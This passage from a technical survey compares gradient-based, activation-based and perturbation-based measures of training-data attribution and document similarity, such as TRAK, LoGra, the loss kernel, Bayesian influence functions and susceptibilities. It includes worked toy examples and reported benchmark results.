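Here φ is the projected gradient of the output, Φ is the table of these vectors for all training examples, and p(A) is the probability that the model gives to A's correct label. TRAK uses the matrix ΦᵀΦ in place of the Hessian. The last factor is the residual, so an example whose correct label gets a probability of 0.99 counts a fiftieth as much as one whose correct label gets 0.5, other things being equal. TRAK then averages over several models trained on random subsets of the data and sets the smallest scores to zero.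 The extra models account for most of the compute. With only one model, TRAK did not predict the effects of further training well in experiments by Wei and colleagues.

The choice of k is a trade-off. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that projection can shrink an example's influence on itself by a factor of about k/d. If k is too small, the scores may no longer separate influential examples from unrelated ones. A larger k requires more computing resources, and *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (2024) found that TRAK's projection takes longer as k grows, while two alternative projections take the same time for any k.

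For a model with eight billion weights and a k of about 4,000, an ordinary projection matrix would take up 128 terabytes. LoGra, the method that Choe and colleagues introduced, needs about one gigabyte. It projects the activations a and the backward signals s separately, then multiplies the two short vectors together. It never computes the full gradient. Choe and colleagues compared LoGra with EK-FAC on Llama 3 8B and a billion tokens of web text, using one A100 GPU:

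| | EK-FAC | LoGra |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 89 GB | 3.5 TB |
| GPU memory while scoring | 75 GB | 15 GB |
| Document pairs scored per second | 12 | 79,004 |

Scoring 256 queries with EK-FAC would have taken an estimated 11,300 GPU hours. LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC in retraining tests on smaller models. The storage it needs grows with the data, and disk space limited the experiment to a billion tokens.

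TrackStar combines most of these corrections. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, process each gradient in four steps:

1. Divide each entry by the typical size of that weight's gradient, which the optimiser has already estimated.
2. Project the result to 65,536 numbers.
3. Multiply by R^(−1/2), where R is a matrix that approximates the Hessian of the projected gradients.
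4. Divide by the vector's length.

The score is the dot product of two such vectors. Both documents go through the same steps, so the score is symmetric and suits clustering. Chang and colleagues applied it to a model with eight billion weights and all 365 million documents in its training data, without filtering. At two bytes per number, gradient vectors of this size for all the documents would take up about 48 terabytes, compared with about three terabytes for activation vectors with 4,096 entries.

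In step 3, Chang and colleagues made the unusual choice to compute R partly from the test questions' own gradients. The first versions kept retrieving documents that resembled the questions' template, such as "is located in the following country", and this change reduces the influence of whatever the questions have in common. It helps when searching for facts, but it makes the similarity of two documents depend on the choice of questions.

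Their experiments also show how much normalisation matters on a large collection. They tested TRAK on finding sentences that state a given fact, where a score of 1 means that a correct sentence always ranks first. TRAK scored 0.401 when each search covered about 300 candidates and 0.001 when it covered 19.6 million. They attribute most of the failure to TRAK not normalising gradient length and using output gradients instead of loss gradients. With millions of candidates, even a rare kind of document with long gradients can fill the top results of every search.

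### Clustering gradients to find skills

Most of this work ranks documents against a query, but in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu, Girit and Tegmark used gradients to sort data into groups. They proposed that a language model's abilities consist of many separate skills, each learned as a unit, and that tokens which need the same skill should have similar gradients. To look for these skills, they took tokens that a small language model predicted well, computed the gradient of the loss for each, and clustered the tokens by the angles between their gradients.

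Some clusters matched a recognisable skill. In one, the next token continued a numbered sequence, and in another it was the line break in text with a fixed line width. The texts within such a cluster could be about anything, so gradients can reveal skills that cut across topics. But Michaud and colleagues judged the clusters by reading them and had to choose the number of clusters in advance, so the result is weak evidence that the model learned each cluster as a unit.

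They clustered tokens because predicting one document can require many skills, and the document's gradient mixes them all. A document's gradient is the sum of one term per token, so it can be split by token. Grosse and colleagues use this to show which words in a training document account for its score. They warn that each token's term also depends on the rest of the text, so a high score on a word doesn't prove that the word itself matters.

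### Tests that favoured gradient cosine

The class-matching check by Hanawa and colleagues was one of three tests in their 2020 comparison of gradient and activation measures:

- **Model randomisation:** the ranking of training examples should change when an untrained network replaces the trained one.
- **Identical class:** the nearest training example should have the label that the model predicts for the query.
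- **Identical subclass:** if the experimenters merge the original classes at random into two big ones and train on those, the nearest example should still come from the query's original class.

| Measure | Randomisation | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Gradient dot product | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
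| Influence function, normalised | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Activation cosine, last layer | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Activation cosine, all layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |

Hanawa and colleagues recommended gradient cosine based on these results. The class tests suit classifiers, where every example has one label, but they don't apply directly to pretraining data because web pages have no such label.

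The same-class test also gives gradients an advantage, because the label is part of the loss. In the three-score example, the gradients of two documents that both end in "Canberra" have a dot product of 0.26, while those of the Canberra and Sydney documents have a dot product of −0.44, even though the model's activations before the last word are identical. The subclass test is fairer, since the training labels don't reveal the original classes. On that test, gradient cosine scored only 0.015 higher than all-layer activation cosine, and both scores varied by more than 0.16 across data sets and models.

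## How are documents compared by perturbing the model?

Influence functions use a model's gradients and curvature at one setting of its weights. Perturbation-based measures instead sample many nearby settings or retrain the model on many random subsets of the data, so they capture shared dependence between documents directly.

Adam and colleagues give a reason not to rely on a single setting of a network's weights. Many settings compute exactly the same function, and which one training reaches is partly an accident. For example, a ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so doubling the weights into it and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the network's output. But this rescaling halves the gradients for the incoming weights and doubles those for the outgoing weights, so gradient similarities can change even though the model behaves identically.

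### The loss kernel

The loss kernel of Adam and colleagues is a table with the covariance of every pair of examples' losses. Computing it takes five steps:

1. Start from the low-loss region, which contains every setting of the weights whose training loss is within a small margin of the trained model's.
2. Replace the region's sharp edge with a probability distribution that favours low loss and closeness to the trained weights.
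3. Draw many settings of the weights from this distribution.
4. At each draw, run the model on every example of interest and record the losses.
5. For each pair of examples, compute the covariance of the two losses over all draws. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation.

The distribution in step 2 is

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2) |w − w\*|²)

where w\* is the trained weights, L is the average training loss and n is the number of training examples. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly a high training loss counts against a setting. The localisation strength γ sets how strongly distance from the trained weights does.

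No one can sample from this distribution directly when there are millions of weights. Step 3 therefore uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Each update is

w ← w − (η/2) [nβ g + γ(w − w\*)] + √η ξ

Here g is the average gradient on a small random batch of training data, η is the step size and ξ is a vector of standard normal random numbers. The first term in the brackets lowers the training loss, the second pulls the weights back towards w\*, and the noise keeps them moving. In theory, if the steps are small enough and the run is long enough, the time the weights spend in each region is proportional to its probability under p(w). In practice, people run several independent chains from w\* and often discard the first draws of each.

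Suppose that five draws give these invented losses:

| Draw | Canberra document | Sydney document | Document about beans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The Canberra and Sydney losses have a covariance of 0.0725 and a correlation of 0.91. For Canberra and beans, the correlation is −0.06. Perturbations that raise the loss on one city document tend to raise it on the other, although the two documents end with competing answers.

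The method computes one gradient on a small batch per sampling step and runs one forward pass over all the examples per draw. It doesn't need a Hessian or gradients for individual examples. The examples can come from outside the training data, because only the sampling steps use training gradients. To map 10,000 images, Adam and colleagues used 15 chains with 500 draws each, or 75 million single-image forward passes. This took three hours on four A100 GPUs.

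### How the sampling settings change the result

Along a direction in which the training loss has curvature c, independently of the other directions, the draws have a standard deviation of 1/√(nβc + γ). The ImageNet map used an nβ of 20 and a γ of 4,000, which give a standard deviation of 0.016 in a flat direction and 0.0065 in one with a curvature of 1,000. If nβ is zero, the training loss has no effect and the draws are Gaussian noise. A very large γ has almost the same result, because it is much larger than nβc in every direction.

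Adam and colleagues varied γ on ImageNet, a set of photographs labelled with 1,000 classes. At low values, an image's neighbours tended to match it in colour. At higher values, colour mattered less and neighbours more often belonged to related categories. The kernel changed little between γ = 900 and γ = 1,500. Because an image's neighbours depend on γ, it is risky to choose γ by how sensible the groups look. Agreement with human categories would then no longer be independent evidence.

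The Gaussian pull towards w\* also depends on distance in weight space. Rescaling a ReLU unit changes that distance, so the loss kernel doesn't fully avoid the problem that motivated it. Adam and colleagues hope that a version defined for unlimited training data would fully avoid it, but they haven't constructed one.

Sampling is harder in language models. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied Pythia-1B, an openly released language model. With the usual localisation, the draws moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the losses came from models that no longer behaved like the one under study. With localisation strong enough to preserve the predictions, the draws reflected only the Gaussian pull and not the loss, so they carried no information about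 the low-loss region. Ji and colleagues avoided the problem by perturbing one component at a time and keeping only draws inside a region where predictions stayed the same.

### Tests on arithmetic and images

Adam and colleagues first tested the loss kernel on a small transformer that had learned two tasks, addition and division modulo 97. (Numbers wrap around at 97, so 3 divided by 2 is 50, because 2 × 50 = 100, which wraps around to 3.) Each task had its own set of tokens. They computed the kernel for 10,000 inputs, half from each task.

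The map showed one cluster for addition, one for division and a small third cluster for divisions of zero, where the answer is always zero. Covariances between tasks were close to zero, while many within a task were much larger. A single axis, computed from how much each input's loss rose under perturbation, separated the tasks with an AUC of 0.931, meaning that a random addition input and a random division input fell in the right order 93.1% of the time.

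The near-zero covariance between tasks matches a simple theorem. Suppose the weights split into two sets, and the loss on every addition input depends only on the first set, while the loss on every division input depends only on the second. The training loss is then a sum of two parts with no weights in common, and so is the squared distance from w\*. This makes p(w) a product of one distribution for each set, so the two sets vary independently. The loss on any addition input is therefore independent of the loss on any division input, and their covariance is exactly zero.

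The assumption that each mechanism has its own weights may not hold in real networks. The same weights often serve several unrelated purposes, and Adam and colleagues call the assumption somewhat unrealistic. They also don't know whether it holds in their arithmetic model. Each task has its own tokens, so the weights that represent those tokens differ between tasks by design. Part of the separation could come from these weights even if the two tasks shared all the others.

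Adam and colleagues' second test used Inception-v1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and 10,000 images it had not been trained on. The map separated animals from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between. Within the animals, dogs, primates, birds and insects formed their own regions. To check this numerically, Adam and colleagues took each image's 30 nearest neighbours with a different label and looked up both labels in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. Neighbours shared a category more often than expected by chance, especially at intermediate levels of the hierarchy. The nearest neighbours of individual images also often shared a texture, shape or layout, which WordNet does not cover.

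They left out same-label pairs, and the map leaves out same-label links, because those correlations can arise without any learning. A classifier's last layer has a set of weights for each label, and noise in those weights raises or lowers the loss on every image with that label together. Adam and colleagues recovered the labels perfectly with ten sampling steps on an untrained model. A cluster of terriers would therefore be poor evidence that the model had learned what terriers have in common. It is better evidence when different dog breeds are close together, because those images have different labels.

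### The local Bayesian influence function

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, read the same covariance as influence. Their local Bayesian influence function (BIF) of a training example A on a query B is

BIF(A, B) = −Cov(L(A), L(B))

The minus sign is there because giving A slightly more weight in training makes settings with a high loss on A less probable. With β = 1, an extra weight of δ multiplies the probability of each setting w by exp(−δ L(A)). If the loss on B tends to be high where the loss on A is high, the average loss on B falls at a rate equal to the covariance. In the example with invented losses, an extra weight of 0.1 on the Sydney document would lower the average loss on the Canberra document by about 0.007.

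The BIF therefore predicts a change in the average loss over many models near the trained one. Whether it also predicts the result of retraining from scratch is a separate question. Kreer and colleagues expect it to if ordinary training behaves roughly like sampling from such a distribution. (When the loss landscape is simple enough, the BIF is approximately a damped influence function.)

In a language model, the same draws can also show which tokens depend on the same weights. Kreer and colleagues did this for Pythia-2.8B on text from the Pile, Pythia's public training dataset. They used correlations so that the tokens with the most variable losses would not dominate. "She" correlated strongly with the French "elle", "3" with "three", and "objectives" with "goals" and "motives".

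These are selected examples, and the results for whole passages were less clear. Kreer and colleagues searched only 400 candidate passages for those with the most influence on an AI assistant's statement of its goals, and neither the BIF nor EK-FAC found any with an obvious connection to it. The top BIF results mostly shared common tokens with the query, such as full stops. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) leaves out pairs of identical tokens when adding up BIF scores over groups, because such pairs may have spuriously high covariances.

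### Does the BIF predict retraining?

Kreer and colleagues used the linear datamodeling score (LDS) to compare the BIF with three gradient methods. The first test used CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, and an image classifier with about two million weights. They retrained the classifier on 100 random subsets, measured the loss on 10,000 test images each time, and repeated the experiment five times.

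The BIF and EK-FAC scored about the same. The BIF was slightly ahead on smaller sets of training images and slightly behind on larger ones, though the gap on the larger sets was within the margin of error. Both consistently scored higher than TRAK and the plain gradient dot product, but TRAK was at a disadvantage because it used only one model instead of its usual several. EK-FAC was about five times faster than the BIF on this small network.

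Three details weaken the test as evidence about retraining:

- **A different correlation:** the usual LDS takes one query at a time and correlates predictions with results across subsets. The formula that Kreer and colleagues give takes one subset at a time and correlates across queries, which also rewards a measure for predicting which queries are hard in general.
- **Different training:** they computed the scores on a model that had seen the data eight times, while the retrained models saw their subsets only once.
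- **Varying scores:** the LDS changed substantially from one repetition to the next, although the BIF and EK-FAC moved together. Kreer and colleagues suggest that the LDS may be unreliable, or that influence functions may miss the true effects of single examples.

The BIF did worse on a language model. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on random halves of a set of 4,096 Wikipedia passages, again 100 times, and predicted the losses on 256 other passages:

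| Measure | LDS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Local BIF | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The BIF's 0.110 was its best result after a wide search over sampling settings. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling in language models, where nobody yet knows how to set β, γ and the step size together, and they expect better samplers to close it. Ji and colleagues' findings make this explanation plausible, but no experiment has confirmed it. Another possible cause is that Kreer and colleagues perturbed only the attention weights in this test. Documents can also share weights in the multilayer perceptron layers, and the BIF would not detect this unless the attention weights reflected it too.

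The BIF was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC at scoring 400 passages against 18 queries on the largest Pythia models tested, largely because EK-FAC requires a one-off fitting step. But the BIF runs every training document through the model again for each draw, so 2,000 draws require 2,000 forward passes per document, while activation similarity requires one. The BIF is therefore practical for comparing thousands of documents in detail, but not for searching a whole pretraining corpus.

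### Susceptibilities

The loss kernel gives one number for a pair of documents, with no indication of which parts of the model they share. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced a measure that keeps this information. They treat each attention head as a component of the model. (A layer has several heads, which carry out attention side by side.) For a token y that follows a context x, the susceptibility of component C is

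χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

Here ℓ is the loss on that token, L is the average loss over the data, and φ is the rise in average loss when only the weights in C move. The term "susceptibility" comes from physics, where it means a material's response to a small outside force. In a language model, the force is a slight increase in how often y follows x in the data, and the response is the change in the expected value of φ.

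Once the average over tokens is subtracted, a negative value means that changes to the head that hurt the model overall also make this token less probable, so the head presumably helps to predict it. A positive value means that such changes make the token more probable, so the head presumably suppresses it.

A token's susceptibilities for all the components form a vector, and tokens with similar vectors count as similar. Averaging the vectors of a document's tokens gives a vector for the document. Baker and colleagues checked whether susceptibilities merely repeated simpler measurements, and found very little correlation with the tokens' losses or with the change in loss after removing a head.

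In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) mapped these vectors for a model with three million weights and 16 attention heads. They coloured each token by type, such as word beginnings, word endings, numbers and spaces. About 95% of the variance lay along one direction, so the map was long and thin. Tokens that most heads help to predict were towards one end, and tokens that most heads suppress were towards the other. Across the width of the map, the tokens formed bands by type. One band contained repeated pairs of tokens, such as a second occurrence of "the cat". It separated from the rest during the same part of training in which, according to earlier studies, the heads that copy repeated text form.

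The map also had a fin of space tokens that follow other spaces. Tokens further out along the fin came after longer runs of spaces, so the model seems to track roughly how many there are. Models trained from three other random initialisations gave similar maps. Wang and colleagues warn that UMAP can distort large distances, and that spaces were probably prominent because their tokeniser often made them separate tokens. They had also chosen the token types in advance, so colouring the map by type couldn't reveal a grouping they hadn't thought of.

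### Finding 510 clusters

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, replaced the visual inspection of maps with a clustering algorithm. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, using 32 components, and formed clusters as follows:

1. Rescale each component's values to the same variance, then subtract each token's average over components. This removes the variation that all components share, which would otherwise dominate the distances.
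2. Link each token to its 45 nearest neighbours, with more weight on closer ones.
3. Pick a random token and simulate a random walk along the links that keeps returning to it. Rank the other tokens by how often the walk visits them.
4. Cut the ranking where the conductance is lowest. Conductance is roughly the share of a group's links that lead out of the group, so a low value means that the group is well separated.
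5. Reject groups of fewer than 20 tokens, and groups that include nearly everything the walk reached. Remove the tokens already handled and start again from another random token.

This gave 510 clusters with an average of 976 tokens, so nearly two-thirds of the tokens ended up in a cluster.

The clusters often split one token by its function. Asterisks for multiplication and asterisks for italics fell into different clusters, and opening quotation marks were separated from closing ones. Other clusters grouped different tokens, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject, or single-letter variable names after a multiplication sign.

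Gordon and colleagues explain this pattern by breaking the distribution of next tokens into modes, which are basic patterns that link kinds of contexts to kinds of continuations. A token's susceptibility vector is then a weighted sum of the model's responses to the modes, minus a constant vector. The weights depend only on the data, and the responses only on the model. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons get similar vectors because their weights are similar. This is also true of tokens that differ only in a mode the model hasn't learned, since its response to that mode is close to zero. The decomposition is exact, but the modes of real text are unknown, so the link between a given cluster and a given mode is a hypothesis.

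They checked the clusters in four ways:

- **Reading samples:** a language model labelled the clusters and people reviewed the labels. In most of 30 randomly chosen clusters, one theme described more than 90% of the tokens.
- **Sparse autoencoders:** 259 clusters, or 50.8%, matched a sparse autoencoder feature that was unusually active on at least 80% of the sampled tokens. Most of these features were active on less than 5% of tokens from other clusters. The features came from Pythia-70M because none were available for the smaller model.
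- **Larger models:** the same groups of tokens remained much better separated than random groups in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. But clustering the larger models from scratch gave only 241 to 358 clusters.
- **Plain noise:** with nβ set to zero, so that the draws ignored the training loss, the algorithm found 288 clusters. They were smaller on average, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer separated.

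The plain-noise check is most relevant to perturbation-based measures because it shows that restricting the perturbations to low-loss settings affects which tokens group together. The other three checks mostly show that the clusters make sense to people or appear in other models. None of the four checks tests whether training on one member of a cluster changes the model's predictions for the others.

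The computations used 16 to 40 H200 GPUs at a time, depending on the model, and each run took up to five days. Most of the evidence on the loss kernel, the BIF and susceptibilities comes from overlapping teams at one research organisation, Timaeus.

### Perturbing the data instead of the weights

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, perturb the training data. They train a new model on each of many random subsets, then fit a linear formula that predicts the output on a query from the training examples in the subset:

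output on q ≈ b + θ₁s₁ + θ₂s₂ + … + θₙsₙ

Here sᵢ is 1 if the subset includes example i and 0 otherwise. The fitted coefficients θ form a vector that describes the query, and comparing these vectors shows which queries depend on the same training examples.

The toy retraining experiment that illustrated the LDS, with the Canberra document as its query, also gives a datamodel. Fitting the six observed losses by least squares, with coefficients that sum to zero, gives −0.525 for the document about Australia's parliament, 0.675 for the Sydney document, −0.125 for the document about France's capital and −0.025 for the document about beans. Suppose another query, about Canberra's lake, had coefficients of −0.4, 0.5, −0.1 and 0. The cosine similarity of the two vectors would be almost 1, because the same documents help and hurt both queries in nearly the same proportions.

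Comparing these vectors is closely related to the loss kernel. If each training example enters a subset independently with probability p, the covariance of the predicted outputs on two queries is

p(1 − p) (θ₁θ′₁ + θ₂θ′₂ + … + θₙθ′ₙ)

where θ and θ′ are the two queries' coefficients. When the output is the loss, the dot product of two datamodel vectors therefore measures how far the losses rise and fall together as the training data changes, just as the loss kernel does for changes to the weights.

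A datamodel is fitted to the results of actual retraining, so it doesn't depend on gradients, a Hessian or a Langevin sampler. But it describes the average outcome of a training procedure, so it can miss quirks of the particular model under study. It also needs a coefficient for every training example, and estimating them all takes too many training runs for the method to be used on the pretraining of a large language model.

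## When must the three measures agree in theory?

If perturbations of the weights are small enough, comparing losses gives nearly the same result as comparing gradients. Comparing gradients gives the same result as comparing activations when the model makes the same kind of error on both documents. All three measures agree when both conditions hold. Otherwise, they can give opposite results for the same pair of documents, even in a model with two weights.

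### The last layer

The last layer of a language model multiplies the final hidden state h by a table of weights to get one score per token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The residual e is the list of these probabilities, minus 1 for the token that really came next. The gradient for the weight that connects entry j of h to score i is eᵢhⱼ. If we multiply matching entries for two positions and add up the results, the sum splits into two factors:

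g · g′ = (e · e′)(h · h′)

Dividing by the lengths shows that the gradient cosine is the residual cosine times the activation cosine. Balles, Archambeau and Zappella (2023), in *A Negative Result on Gradient Matching for Selective Backprop*, derive the same formula for a layer that also adds a constant to each score. The added constant changes h · h′ to h · h′ + 1. They use the formula to compare every pair of examples in a batch with almost no computation beyond the forward pass.

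The Canberra and Sydney documents have the same hidden state after "is", so their activation cosine there is 1. Their residuals, (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, −0.7, 0.1), have a cosine of −0.93, so the last-layer gradient cosine is also −0.93.

Different next tokens don't always make the residuals point in opposite directions. Suppose the model instead gives Canberra and Sydney 0.1 each and Melbourne 0.8. The residuals become (−0.9, 0.1, 0.8) and (0.1, −0.9, 0.8), with a dot product of 0.46. Training on either document now lowers the loss on the other, because it reduces the probability of Melbourne, which is wrong for both.

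With two possible answers, all residuals lie along one line, so the gradient cosine equals the activation cosine for examples with the same label and its negative for examples with different labels. With many possible answers, the residual cosine can show whether two examples share a label even before training. For an untrained classifier that gives each of 1,000 labels a probability of 0.001, the residual cosine is 1 for two images with the same label and about −0.001 for two with different labels. This helps explain how Adam and colleagues could recover image labels perfectly by perturbing an untrained model.

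The residual disappears from the formula if we take gradients of the scores instead of the loss. In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) define a similarity called the trace neural tangent kernel, which sums the dot products of these gradients over all scores and normalises the result. If we apply it only to the last layer's weight table, it is exactly the cosine similarity of the final activations. Any difference between the full kernel and this cosine similarity must therefore come from earlier layers or from added constants.

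### Every layer and every token

The same formula works for any linear layer, with the layer's input activations a in place of h and the backward signal s in place of e. A document's gradient adds up one such product per token, so the dot product of two documents' gradients in a layer is a sum over every pair of tokens:

g · g′ = sum over t and u of (sₜ · s′ᵤ)(aₜ · a′ᵤ)

Here t runs over the tokens of one document and u over those of the other. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds up these products over layers to get the dot product for the whole network. The trick also saves memory when the documents are short enough. According to *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024), two tables of token-by-token products take less memory than the gradients if 2n² is less than the number of weights in the layer, where n is the number of tokens. For a layer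 with 4,096 inputs and outputs, this holds for documents up to about 2,900 tokens long.

The activation measures fit the same pattern. If we take the dot product of two pooled activation vectors and multiply it out, we also get a sum of aₜ · a′ᵤ over pairs of tokens, but with weights that someone fixed in advance:

| Measure | Weight on the pair of tokens t and u |
|---|---|
| Last token only | 1 for the two last tokens, 0 for all others |
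| Mean pooling | The same for every pair |
| RDS+ | Larger for later tokens |
| Gradient dot product | sₜ · s′ᵤ, which can be negative |

A gradient comparison in one layer therefore agrees with mean pooling if the backward signals are the same at every token of both documents. It has less in common with RepSim, which compares only the final hidden states of the two documents' last tokens. Unless training adds an end marker, those states have no next token as a target and so no residual, and the last layer's gradient gives them no weight.

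The layer that converts tokens to vectors is an extreme case. Its input is the token's identity, so aₜ · a′ᵤ is 1 for the same token and 0 otherwise. *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness* (2025) uses this fact to compute gradient overlaps efficiently. Two paraphrases with no tokens in common have zero gradient similarity in this layer.

Charpiat and colleagues derived a similar result for a whole network with a single output f and no shared weights. The dot product of the output's gradients on x and x′ is

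sum over activations i of λᵢ aᵢ(x) aᵢ(x′)

In a fully connected network, the gradient similarity of inputs x and x′ is the sum of λᵢaᵢ(x)aᵢ(x′) over all activations i, where aᵢ(x) is the value of activation i on x (with a constant activation of 1 to account for biases). The weight λᵢ is the sum, over the neurons that receive activation i, of each neuron's effect on the output for x times its effect on the output for x′. An activation that both inputs share therefore counts for little if the neurons that receive it barely affect the output for one of them. Ordinary activation similarity also adds up products of activations, but its weights don't depend on the inputs.

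Charpiat and colleagues also prove that if two inputs have identical gradients in such a network, every activation that can affect the output is identical too. Identical RepSim vectors don't guarantee identical gradients, because two inputs can reach the same final state through different earlier activations. The theorem is weaker for networks that reuse weights. Transformers apply the same weights at every token, so identical gradients only guarantee that certain weighted sums over tokens are identical.

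Influence functions keep the two factors separate if the curvature splits in the way that EK-FAC first assumes. Without damping, the score for two tokens is then

(s · S⁻¹ s′)(a · A⁻¹ a′)

where A is the average of a aᵀ over the training data and S is the average of s sᵀ. Multiplying by A⁻¹ amounts to whitening the activations without subtracting their mean. Whitened activation similarity is therefore closer to an influence function than plain activation similarity is. Damping and EK-FAC's later correction to the curvatures make the split inexact.

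The Adam optimiser breaks the link more thoroughly because it rescales each weight's update separately, so the update no longer splits into a residual part and an activation part. Ding and colleagues approximate the update to make fast computation possible again. They also measured how much the optimiser matters by retraining a model on random subsets of its data, once with plain gradient descent and once with Adam. The values of individual training examples under the two optimisers had a correlation of only 0.06.

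### From perturbations to gradients

Kreer and colleagues connect the covariance of two losses to gradients in three steps:

1. Assume that the trained weights w\* are at a minimum of the training loss, and approximate the distribution of perturbed weights by a Gaussian centred there. In the notation used for the loss kernel, its covariance is Σ = (nβH + γI)⁻¹, where H is the Hessian of the average training loss and I is the identity matrix.
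2. Approximate each document's loss by its value at w\*, plus a gradient term g · Δ and a curvature term ½ Δ · H(A)Δ. Here Δ is the perturbation and H(A) is the Hessian of document A's own loss.
3. Compute the covariance of the two approximations. Products of a gradient term and a curvature term average out to zero, because Δ and −Δ are equally likely.

The result is

Cov(L(A), L(B)) ≈ g(A) · Σ g(B) + ½ tr(H(A) Σ H(B) Σ)

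where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The gradient part is large when the two gradients agree along directions in which the weights can move. The curvature part is large when both losses bend along the same directions. (The full expansion has further terms, some of which can be as large as the curvature part.)

The gradient part is a damped influence function, apart from its sign and a constant factor. Taking nβ out of Σ turns it into

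(1/nβ) g(A) · (H + λI)⁻¹ g(B), with λ = γ/(nβ)

Kreer and colleagues use the summed training loss and β = 1, which makes the matrix (H + γI)⁻¹. Choosing a localisation strength is therefore much like choosing a damping constant. The ImageNet map's settings are equivalent to a damping constant of 200.

Three limits follow from the formula:

- **Very strong localisation:** if γ is much larger than nβ times every curvature, Σ is close to I/γ. The covariance becomes the plain gradient dot product divided by γ, and the correlation becomes the gradient cosine.
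- **Weak localisation and a large nβ:** the gradient part approaches an ordinary influence function, provided that H has an inverse.
- **Larger perturbations:** doubling Σ doubles the gradient part but quadruples the curvature part, so gradients explain less and less of the covariance.

If neither document's loss has negative curvature, the curvature part can't be negative. Larger perturbations can then make documents with opposing gradients look alike.

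If we add a little random noise to the last layer only, the correlation between two tokens' losses is approximately the residual cosine times the activation cosine. When the residuals point the same way, all three measures give the same number.

Gradients and perturbations also agree when two documents rely on entirely separate weights. The gradient dot product is then zero, and so is the loss covariance, by the theorem that Adam and colleagues tested on addition and division. Activation similarity can still be high, because the documents may send the same activations into a layer but depend on different neurons in its output. In that case, a · a′ is large while s · s′ is zero.

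Susceptibilities are an exception to the link with gradients. They use the covariance between a token's loss and the average loss. The average loss has zero gradient at a minimum, so the gradient term of this covariance vanishes, and susceptibilities depend on curvature and higher-order terms.

### Where the Gaussian approximation breaks down

The derivation requires the low-loss region to be roughly an ellipsoid, which it often isn't in neural networks. For example, if a network outputs the product of its two weights, w₁w₂, and the target is zero, the loss is ½(w₁w₂)². This is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the low-loss region is a cross along the two axes. The Hessian is zero at the centre of the cross, so a Gaussian based on it and the localisation strength spreads equally in all directions. However, the loss is 8 at (2, 2) and zero at (2.83, 0), which is about equally far from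 the centre.

More training data doesn't solve the problem. In a regular statistical model, which has an invertible Hessian, the distribution approaches a Gaussian as the data grows. Here the arms of the cross get thinner, but the region remains a cross. Kreer and colleagues therefore say that the assumption behind the expansion doesn't hold for deep networks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses the same expansion, but only as geometric intuition.

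Adding γ makes the matrix invertible, but it doesn't make the region an ellipsoid. It also gives the flattest directions the most weight, because the perturbations are largest there. In a small image classifier with about 12,500 weights, Keenan and colleagues found that 127 directions accounted for 90% of the total curvature. Along most of the others, the size of the perturbations depends mainly on γ. The Gaussian approximation is also least reliable there, because higher-order terms can matter more than the curvature.

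In practice, training usually stops before a minimum, so the training loss still has a slope at w\*. The perturbed weights therefore tend to drift away from w\* instead of staying centred on it. A small step size and strong localisation limit the drift, but they also bring the result closer to plain gradient similarity.

### One example through all three measures

A linear model with squared loss avoids these problems, since its loss has no terms beyond the curvature term. Let the model predict w · x, where x plays the role of the activation vector, and let the loss be half the squared residual r. Add independent Gaussian noise with variance v to each weight. The prediction on x shifts by some amount u, and the loss changes by ru + u²/2. For two examples, the shifts have covariance c = v(x · x′), and the covariance of the losses is exactly

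r r′ c + c²/2

Take three training examples:

- **A:** x = (1, 0), r = 1
- **B:** x = (1, 0), r = −1
- **C:** x = (0.6, 0.8), r = 0

A and B have the same input but different targets, and the model predicts the midpoint of those targets. It fits C exactly. The gradient of each loss is rx, and the three gradients add up to zero, so the model is at a minimum of its training loss.

| Pair | Activation cosine | Gradient cosine | Loss correlation, v = 0.01 | v = 1 | v = 100 |
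|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | −1 | −0.99 | −0.33 | 0.96 |
| A and C | 0.6 | Undefined | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

The activations of A and B are identical, their gradients are opposite, and their loss correlation can be almost anything in between. A small rise in the prediction moves it away from A's target and towards B's, so A's loss rises and B's falls. But if the prediction rises by 10, it ends up far above both targets, and the losses rise from 0.5 each to 60.5 for A and 40.5 for B. The correlation changes sign at v = 2.

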